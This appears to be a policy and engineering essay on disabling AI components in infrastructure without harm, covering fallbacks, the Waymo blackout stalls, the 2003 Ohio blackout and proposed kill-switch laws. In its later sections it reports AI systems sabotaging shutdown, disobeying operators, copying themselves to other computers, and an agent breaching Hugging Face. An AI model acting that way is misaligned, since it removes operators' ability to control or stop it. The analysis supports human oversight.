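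Closing the tank's inlet keeps the road from flooding, but the taps will eventually run dry, firefighters will lose their supply, and dirty groundwater may seep into pipes that have lost pressure. If the town draws the level down by 0.25 metres an hour, a tank at 3 metres lasts 12 hours, so a closed inlet is a safe state only for that long.

A power grid has almost no such reserve, because generation must match consumption from second to second. When generation falls short, automatic relays cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. If that fails, the grid blacks out, which is itself dangerous and slow to reverse. In August 2003, a blackout in the United States and Canada affected about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).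 Some parts of the United States waited four days for power.

A reliable off switch may be enough for a burner, but a grid operator who disables an AI component needs something else to take over its work almost at once.

### When disabling is harmless

Five conditions have to hold at the moment of disabling:

1. Someone, or an automatic monitor, notices the need in time. If the tank's inlet valve takes 10 minutes to close and the water rises by up to 1 centimetre a minute, the level can rise another 10 centimetres after the command. In a tank 5 metres deep, a decision to close the valve at 4.95 metres may come too late.
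2. The switch works without the AI component's cooperation and without its network. A program that has frozen cannot carry out an instruction to hand over control. A selector in the PLC, between the AI component and the valve, still works.
3. The process can reach a safe state from its present one. "Closed" may be a safe position for a valve, but slamming a large valve shut can send a pressure wave through the pipe and burst it.
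4. A fallback exists and has enough capacity. Hand control is the natural fallback for the two valves at Yokkaichi, but it would not help if a hundred valves needed attention at once. Whether people who have lost practice can still take over is a separate difficulty.
5. No other system depends on the AI component's output without anyone knowing. A pumping station upstream might use the tank's demand forecast to schedule its pumps. If the forecast stops and the station's program keeps using the last one, the station will pump for yesterday's weather.

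An emergency can break several of these conditions at once. A storm that makes a model's output unreliable may also cut its communications and keep the operators busy elsewhere.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis can send a question to remote staff when a scene is unclear. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

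The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases the software sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

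A queue like this can grow quickly once demand passes capacity. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait almost 14 minutes for an answer. Waymo has not published the real rates, but it acknowledges that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

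Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. This is consistent with the count of at least 63 retrievals from the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is inconsistent with these figures, and it probably counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not show how many cars were stuck at dark signals.

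*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff left many incidents unrecorded and that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

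Most of the trouble came from a response that was cautious for each car considered alone. A robotaxi that waits for confirmation avoids driving into a junction by mistake, but it may block the junction. Stolte and colleagues observe that engineers must consider neighbouring systems when judging whether a safe state is suitable, because other road users have to adapt to the stopped vehicle. In San Francisco, those road users included ambulances, buses and other Waymo cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as independent.

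Waymo cars still blocked streets after the company suspended its service, and the city received the most reports after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. Cars that could still move could park or drive to a depot, but a car stuck in an intersection stayed there until someone answered its request or came to fetch it.

The need to act also became apparent late. At 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension, San Francisco's mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire truck (Mass Transit, 2026). Before taking over a car, firefighters would try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff could not move the car, the company could release it to them. Every step after the hand signals required company staff to be free to respond. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi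 risk in emergencies* (2025), although in its filing Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, not lost connections.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and its records support the request. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response.

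Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces requests. SFCTA reports further training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per car, so outsiders cannot check whether the fallback is now large enough. In April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order.

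These measures have not ended the stoppages. More than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in a parking area at the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service after cars became stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it did better, agreeing to stop before heavy rain arrived, when its cars could still get off the road (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Stopping early means losing some rides, and it requires a forecast, which a city does not have for a substation fire.

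### Ohio, August 2003

The software that failed before the 2003 blackout was a conventional alarm program, not AI, at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. It warned operators, by sound and on screen, when a line or other important equipment was no longer in its normal condition, but it did not control any equipment.

The last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until its memory buffers overflowed. The computer running it failed at 2:41 p.m. A standby computer took over automatically, but the alarm program was still stalled after the transfer, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. This kind of redundancy protects against hardware failure but not against a software fault that is transferred to the standby.

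The failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. At 3:08 p.m. the computer staff finished restarting the main computer. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. In the control room, the pens on some paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line.

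Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring grid operators phoned to warn FirstEnergy's operators, who discounted the warnings because their own system showed no alarms. At 3:42 p.m., 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator first told the computer staff that the alarms were not working. The blackout began a few minutes after 4 p.m.

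The rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements, so operators could have fallen back on checking them screen by screen. This would have been slow, particularly when the screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual 1 to 3, but nobody tried it because nobody in the control room knew that the alarms had stopped.

FirstEnergy also lost its automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants to match demand, for two periods of 13 or 14 minutes. A backup controller covered most of the first period, and the Task Force found no apparent effect on the blackout. However, the unnoticed loss of a program that only gave warnings helped cause the blackout. Losing an AI leak detector such as Gimhae's could be dangerous in the same way if managers had stopped checking the night flows themselves and nobody told them the detector was off.

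By the time the staff understood the problem, switching the system off had also become risky. The only known remedy was a cold reboot, a complete restart of the control system. The staff discussed this but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious condition and a restart would have left operators with even fewer tools for an unknown length of time. The restart would have been much safer an hour earlier, when all three lines were still in service.

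The alarm failure was one of several causes, and the Task Force also blamed untrimmed trees and a poor understanding of the grid. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. This is fair, since FirstEnergy's alarm system could have been set up to report its own failure but was not.

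WECC's *TOP-010-1* now requires grid operators to have a separate monitor that notifies them when the alarm processor fails. The monitor can use a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence sets off a warning. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor should not stop the monitor too. The monitor also needs to test whether alarms are getting through. A heartbeat that showed only that the program was running would have missed the fault in Ohio, just as the diagnostics did. Sending a harmless test alarm through the program every minute and checking that it came out would have exposed the fault almost at once.

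### Hazards of the switch itself

A mechanism for disabling an AI component can also act when it should not. If a faulty float switch causes the tank's overflow trip to close the inlet and nobody notices for 12 hours, the town runs out of water. Staff who grow tired of frequent false trips are also tempted to bypass the mechanism.

Voting among sensors reduces false trips. Suppose a float switch gives a false signal once in 10 years on average, and a technician repairs it within a day. If either of two switches can close the inlet, false trips occur about once in 5 years. If two of three switches must agree, a false trip requires a second false signal during the one-day repair of the first switch. With a rate λ of 0.1 a year and a repair time τ of 1/365 of a year, the false-trip rate is 6λ²τ, or about one in 6,000 years. The formula assumes independent faults, and false trips would be much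 more frequent if ice could jam all three floats.

Engineers can also limit the consequences of a false trip by choosing the mildest action that deals with the problem. If a monitor wrongly moves the valve from the AI component to the PID controller, the utility may pay for a little extra electricity, whereas wrongly closing the inlet starts a 12-hour countdown. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for removing the AI component's authority and a much higher one for stopping the plant, although frequent transfers of control have to be smooth.

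An attacker could also use a remote off switch for an AI component to interrupt a service, or to force it onto a weaker fallback at a busy hour. In 2017, intruders planted malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the plant shut down. California's electronic orders to clear an emergency zone carry a similar risk, since anyone able to forge one could move a fleet of taxis out of a district.

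A network intruder cannot reach a hard-wired switch in the cabinet beside the tank, but the operator is some kilometres away. The utility can install a remote switch as well and limit what it can do. The remote switch might be able to transfer the valve to the PID controller, but not to close the inlet or return control to the AI component. Restoring the AI component would then require a person at the cabinet. An intruder who reached the remote switch could make the tank run less efficiently, but could not use it to flood the road or empty the tank.

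Staff also have to be willing to use the switch. The operators at Yokkaichi were unsure whether they could stop the AI, and in Ohio the staff judged a restart too dangerous to attempt. A utility can deal with both problems by writing down who may disable the component and by practising on quiet days. Each drill carries a small risk, but it lets staff discover a corroded selector or wrong PID controller settings while the tank is at 3 metres and someone is standing beside it.

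## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Almost no rules require utilities to hold such drills. A Montana law on AI in critical infrastructure is in force, but it requires a written policy rather than a working shutdown mechanism. The European Union's AI Act requires a means of stopping certain AI systems, but this requirement doesn't apply to infrastructure until December 2027. The most detailed official advice on returning a plant to conventional control is voluntary. Explicit requirements for determinism are even rarer, and the clearest is in a draft rule for medicine manufacturers.

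### Functional safety standards

Companies must follow IEC 61508 only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Its 2010 edition contains no general rule on AI, but one table of software techniques lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for safety integrity levels (SIL) 2, 3 and 4. In this technique, software diagnoses and repairs faults while the system is running. Engineers who still want to use it at those levels must justify the choice and get the safety assessor's agreement.

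Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions, which goes further than that one entry. The rest of the standard supports this reading better, because it calls for engineers to derive software from written requirements step by step and to verify each step. Nobody can do this for the weights of a trained network. The IEC has been preparing a third edition, but the 2010 edition was still current when Lundteigen wrote in 2026.

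The standard lists predictable behaviour among the desirable properties of a software design and recommends designs with a guaranteed maximum response time, but it does not require determinism as such. It also has no rule for disabling an AI component, because it covers the safety function that protects the process from whatever the ordinary controls do.

Engineers may not claim that an ordinary control system, one not built to the standard, fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose such a system uses an AI component to control the tank's inlet valve, and the overflow trip fails on one demand in 200. The lowest overflow rate the utility can claim is then about once in 2,300 years. If the component raised the water to the trip level once a month, the tank would overflow about once in 17 years. An AI component that performs no safety function can therefore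 still invalidate a safety case by triggering the trip too often.

ISO and the IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts uses of AI into levels by how they relate to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system | A network replaces the float switch's logic |
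| B | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system | An AI tool writes the trip's program |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model works the inlet valve, and so decides how often the trip has to act |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A leak detector runs on a separate computer |

Levels A and B each have two grades, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify further methods that give the required properties. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be Class I, whereas a large language model is hard to place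 outside Class III.

K-water's dosing models and the valve controller at Yokkaichi appear to belong to level C, which makes that level the most relevant to current practice. The report describes designs in which a conventional system keeps an AI component within limits or takes over from it, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. A joint group has been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, so a utility could require compliance with TS 22440 in a purchase contract.

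### A draft rule that demands determinism

In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a draft addition to its manufacturing rules for medicines. The draft allows only deterministic, static models in critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Static models do not keep learning while in use. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses.

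The two conditions work better together than alone, because a controller can be deterministic while it keeps learning, and a language model with frozen weights can still sample its words randomly. A dosing network with frozen weights could meet both.

Under the draft, even a deterministic model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, on test data that its developers have kept separate from the training data. The draft also has rules for controlling changes, monitoring performance and human review during operation, but none for an off switch or a fallback. It would bind medicine manufacturers, not utilities, and only once the Commission adopts a final text.

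### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to infrastructure through its list of high-risk uses, which includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example, and describes such components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. This suggests that an ordinary controller falls outside the list.

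Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. But the article does not explicitly require the process the system controls to be safe as well. At the tank, a program could stop cleanly and leave the PLC holding the valve 80% open. A sensible provider would count that as a failure to reach a safe state, but the wording allows a narrower reading.

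Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent in their performance throughout their life. A non-deterministic system can perform consistently if its error rate stays steady while individual answers vary. The article says robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so providers can choose another method. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Companies that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, but the logs do not guarantee that anyone can rerun a decision.

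These duties fall on the providers of high-risk systems and, in part, on the organisations that use them. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and they exclude optimisation tools. This makes sense for a tool that only reduces an electricity bill, but losing such a tool can still disrupt a service. Suppose a scheduler lets the tank fall to 1.5 metres every evening and refills it to 3 metres overnight, when electricity is cheap. During the morning peak, the town draws the level down by 0.5 metres an hour for four hours, even with the inlet fully open. If the scheduler stops at 10 p.m. and the PLC keeps the evening setpoint of 1.5 metres, the tank runs dry three hours into the peak, even though no safety function has failed and no condition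 has occurred that would activate the trip.

A PLC that returns to a setpoint of 3 metres whenever the scheduler stops sending signals is a cheap remedy, but the exclusion removes the legal reason to check whether anyone has provided one. A lawyer could argue that a scheduler whose loss leaves firefighters without water meets the second half of the Act's definition, because its failure endangers people. Commission guidelines do not override the Act, so a court would have to settle the point.

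### Voluntary guidance for operators

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued practical joint guidance for operators that matches AI uses to the layers of a plant. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), partly because they can present false information as fact.

The guidance covers most of what an operator needs to disable a component without harm. Any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They should write ways of bypassing or replacing the AI into their existing safety and incident procedures. They should also keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.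 A utility might learn from this inventory that an upstream pumping station uses the tank's forecast.

Some OT devices now come with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. CISA recommends contracts that specify when AI features can be turned on or off and give the operator control over this. It also advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud. Without such terms, only the manufacturer might be able to disable the AI in a utility's controller.

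The thresholds are the weakest part of CISA's guidance, because it gives no figures for them. Its one worked example is a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets for adopting the model, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but no point at which staff should stop using it. Figures would differ from plant to plant, so CISA could hardly prescribe them, but an operator who copied the example would have no criterion for switching the model off.

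CISA recommends logging the time, inputs and outputs of each AI system, testing on non-production equipment first, and keeping people involved wherever AI actively controls equipment. It does not ask for determinism. It also advises operators to keep refining models with new plant data. This can keep a model accurate as pipes and pumps age, but each update also produces a component that the earlier tests did not cover, so a utility has to be prepared to repeat the tests every time it updates the model. CISA partly addresses this by recommending validation in simulation before deployment.

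The guidance states that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. It also warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than operational technology (OT), and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

NIST has started work on a profile, a guide that applies its general framework for AI risk to critical infrastructure. According to the concept note by Sheh and Stanley, dated 7 April 2026, the profile will address deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. In the note's examples, robots and vehicles would have "deterministic fail-safe controllers" alongside redundant safety systems, and optimisation systems would degrade gracefully while alerting human supervisors. For robots and vehicles, then, the controller that makes the machine safe would be deterministic, but the learned model might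 not be. Another example, a "deterministic diagnostic assistant", applies the word to the AI itself.

The profile is also meant to harmonise definitions across AI and infrastructure, and "deterministic" would be a good term to define first. The concept note only invites contributions and sets no requirements.

### Montana's two versions

In 2025 a state legislature came close to making a fallback compulsory. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as first introduced, applied to any critical infrastructure facility that an AI system controlled in whole or in part. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, had three duties:

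1. It had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.
2. In a full shutdown, it had to consider the disruption to critical infrastructure that might result.
3. It had to have a risk policy with a fallback mechanism, and review and test that policy every year, so that it could keep the facility running without the AI.

The version the Montana Legislature enacted has none of these duties. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) instead requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", taking account of NIST's framework or another recognised one. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The section sets no deadline for the policy and does not require anyone to test it. A utility could therefore comply even if it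 connected a model to an inlet valve in January and wrote its policy in the summer.

The enacted law also covers fewer systems. It applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but it does not define the phrase. In Colorado's 2024 AI law, the same phrase refers to decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It is unclear whether a control action such as opening a valve by 40% would count. The enacted law also exempts AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, and a supplier might argue that routine control is such a task.

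Another, less noticed change could matter more. The Act mainly aims to restrict government. State and local bodies may limit the private use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as one such interest. The enacted law lists the development of a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana regulator could still try to require an off switch, but would have to argue for an interest that the legislature had removed from the text.

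The bill's original duties used the vague phrase "a reasonable amount of time", and for a power grid a reasonable time may be too short for any person to react. The bill also required a return to human control, although the tank's PID controller would usually be a better substitute than an operator some kilometres away. CISA's wording avoids this problem by accepting either traditional automation or manual control. A small waterworks with one advisory model might also find a yearly test burdensome, although it could do the test by working without the model's advice for a day.

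These arguments support redrafting the duties rather than deleting them. A policy document can help a utility think through a failure, but only a test would show whether the fallback works. The bill as introduced required that test and also required the deployer to weigh the harm a shutdown might do. Few later proposals include both requirements.

### Ordering a provider to shut a model down

U.S. and UK lawmakers have since turned their attention from infrastructure operators to the companies that supply powerful AI models. The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, provided the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could adjust these definitions annually.

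The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include cases where a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, or where its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, such as when a system disobeys its operator in a context relating to critical infrastructure.

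After such an incident the department could order the company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which would help investigators replay what happened. The bill contains no other requirement about repeatability.

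When the department writes its general rules, the bill requires it to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider graduated steps, such as moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders requires neither. An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, a test that covers the danger from the model but not the damage from losing it. The company must tell users about the order as soon as practicable, but only after the department has issued it.

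Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI kill switch bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents inside structured testing, where the breach began, and that one of the models was unreleased. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

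*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) is a proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. The amendment would let ministers take powers to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in one. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational compromise that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises and complete a review before restarting. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days.

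The exercises would test whether a data centre could receive and carry out the shutdown order, but not whether a waterworks could manage without the data centre. Closing a data centre that many essential services use could cause large-scale disruption, which falls within Sobel's definition of catastrophic risk. The amendment also allows the minister to order the shutdown of a single AI system, which would be milder, but does not require the minister to try that first.

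Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the amendment among those before the Commons on 16 June. The Bill went to the House of Lords the next day, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the Lords were calling in September for an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI.

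In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents with AI agents and promised to consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled its own amendment, aimed at understanding how AI cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

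### The case for a compulsory fallback

PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, makes the best argument for requiring operators to prepare. In evidence to the committee examining the British bill, it pointed out that the bill did not require operators to be able to disable a learning system, or to have a fallback once they had done so. The group argued that an operator without a fallback has a reason to keep a system running even when it behaves strangely, because disabling it causes an immediate and visible blackout, while leaving it on may turn out well.

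Some invented figures show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose cutting off a town's water would cost £1 million, and leaving a faulty component in charge might cause £10 million of damage. An operator who compares only these costs will disable the component if the chance of damage is above 10%. If a fallback can keep the water flowing for an extra £20,000, disabling the component is worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%. The fallback therefore makes the operator more willing to act on early suspicions, which are usually weak.

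The Ohio blackout supports the argument, because FirstEnergy's staff rejected a restart when they feared losing the tools they still had. PauseAI UK itself cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update is good evidence of the harm caused by losing software without a fallback, but weaker evidence about incentives, because the computers crashed before anyone could choose to keep them running.

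The Bill already let a minister direct companies to remove or disable equipment in a national security case. PauseAI UK objects that the minister could give this direction to an operator that has no technical means of complying. The minister must normally consult the operator first and can skip this step only for national security reasons; urgency alone is not enough. The group therefore proposed that operators identify their essential functions, maintain a degraded mode for them, and be able to disable or isolate learning systems. Operators would also periodically test the degraded mode and their ability to disable or isolate these systems, and report the results. As a milder alternative, the group suggested official guidance within 12 months, with a duty to regulate if the guidance proved insufficient.

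The group also warns that shutdown may become harder as AI agents learn to copy themselves to other computers. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that success rates on self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. This is a concern for agents with network access, but it matters much less for the tank, where a selector in the PLC can take control of the valve from an AI component no matter how many copies of it exist elsewhere.

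### The dispute over mandatory shutdown

Supporters of a shutdown requirement say companies should not be left to decide whether they can stop their systems. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut those models down. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the American bill in principle and compares it to existing laws for infrastructure operators in Australia and Germany.

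Marlin also lists problems with a kill switch in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Nobody can shut down a misbehaving system until they notice the misbehaviour. Stopping an agent does not undo a break-in it has already carried out. Criminals can run open or foreign models that American orders do not reach. A false alarm could shut down a critical system, and attackers would try to steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge a shutdown order.

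These objections are strongest against a central switch for a model with thousands of customers. A selector beside one water tank controls one valve, and a false alarm there only slightly reduces efficiency while the PID controller takes over, so an attacker gains little from it. Late detection is a problem in both cases, but an operator with a good fallback can reasonably act on a doubtful alarm, whereas an official deciding whether to stop a model nationwide will probably wait for better evidence.

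An official order can cut off an AI service even for users it does not cover. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reports that the restriction applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call does not mention any damage to infrastructure, and few operators at that time would have connected such a model to their equipment.

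TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends that businesses keep a redundant system ready so they can switch to another model. This would only partly protect infrastructure. If a model were withdrawn, all its customers would look for a substitute in the same hour, and other suppliers might not have the capacity, much as Waymo's remote staff could not answer every car at once. The substitute would also be a different component, so the utility's existing test results would not apply to it. If the two models shared a weakness, the government might suspend both.

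If a provider stopped inference at its data centre, the harm to an operator would depend on what the model does. A utility that uses a hosted language model to draft maintenance reports would write them by hand for a while. If the same model chose chemical doses at 40 treatment plants, all 40 would need another source of setpoints at once, and there might not be enough experienced staff to supply them. A small frozen model on the plant's own computer would keep working. The American bill would not cover most such models, because random forests and dosing networks cost far less than $100 million to train.

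A power to shut down widely used models therefore makes fallbacks more important for operators, but neither emergency proposal requires them. The case is stronger for the local duty that Montana dropped and PauseAI UK proposed, under which each operator would have to be able to disable its own AI component, continue without it, and prove this by testing. It would also help when a supplier goes bankrupt or a cable breaks, which will happen more often than an emergency order.

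| Text | Repeatability | Disabling | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Predictable behaviour, bounded response time | Safe state for the process; no rule for AI components | Companies whose law, regulator or contract requires it | 2010 edition; revision in preparation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirement | Describes supervision and takeover | Nobody | Published 2024; TS 22440 to follow |
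| Draft Annex 22 | Static and deterministic models for critical uses | No switch or fallback | EU medicine manufacturers, once final | Draft of July 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Consistent performance, event logs | A stop that ends in a safe state; backup plans optional | Providers and users of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for infrastructure |
| CISA guidance | Logs and testing | Return to conventional or manual control at set thresholds | Nobody | Published December 2025 |
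| NIST concept note | Names deterministic behaviour | Names fail-safe operation | Nobody | April 2026; profile planned |
| Montana law | None | None; a risk policy after deployment | Deployers of "critical" AI in infrastructure | In force since 2025 |
| UK amendment | None | Shutdown on a minister's order | Data centre operators | Proposed 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Preserve weights and data after an order | Shutdown on the department's order | Large AI providers | In committee, November 2026 |

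## How far a trained model can be made to repeat its answers

A supplier would have little trouble meeting a rule like the draft Annex 22, which allows only static, deterministic models in critical uses, with a small frozen network on a dedicated controller. Meeting it with an LLM on a shared server is much harder, because the LLM's answers can vary even after engineers have switched off all deliberate randomness, and removing the remaining variation usually slows the server down.

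### Where the variation comes from

Sampling, the random choice of each next token (a word or word fragment), is the only source of variation that engineers add on purpose. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same answer.

In practice, rounding makes it harder to get a model to repeat its answers. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. LLMs commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format precise to only two or three decimal digits. The next number after 1 in BF16 is 1.0078125, so the computer must round any value in between to one or the other.

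The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043.

- (a + b) + c: The sum of a and b is 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is past the halfway point of about 1.0039, so BF16 rounds it up to 1.0078125.
- a + (b + c): The sum of b and c is 1.0027, which BF16 rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which again rounds down to 1.

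A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most LLMs, adds numbers in different orders because it divides long sums among many cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores. If the GPU has one sum of four numbers, it may give half to each core and combine the results, as (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four such sums, it can keep both cores busy by giving each of them whole sums, and a core then adds the four numbers in each sum one after another.

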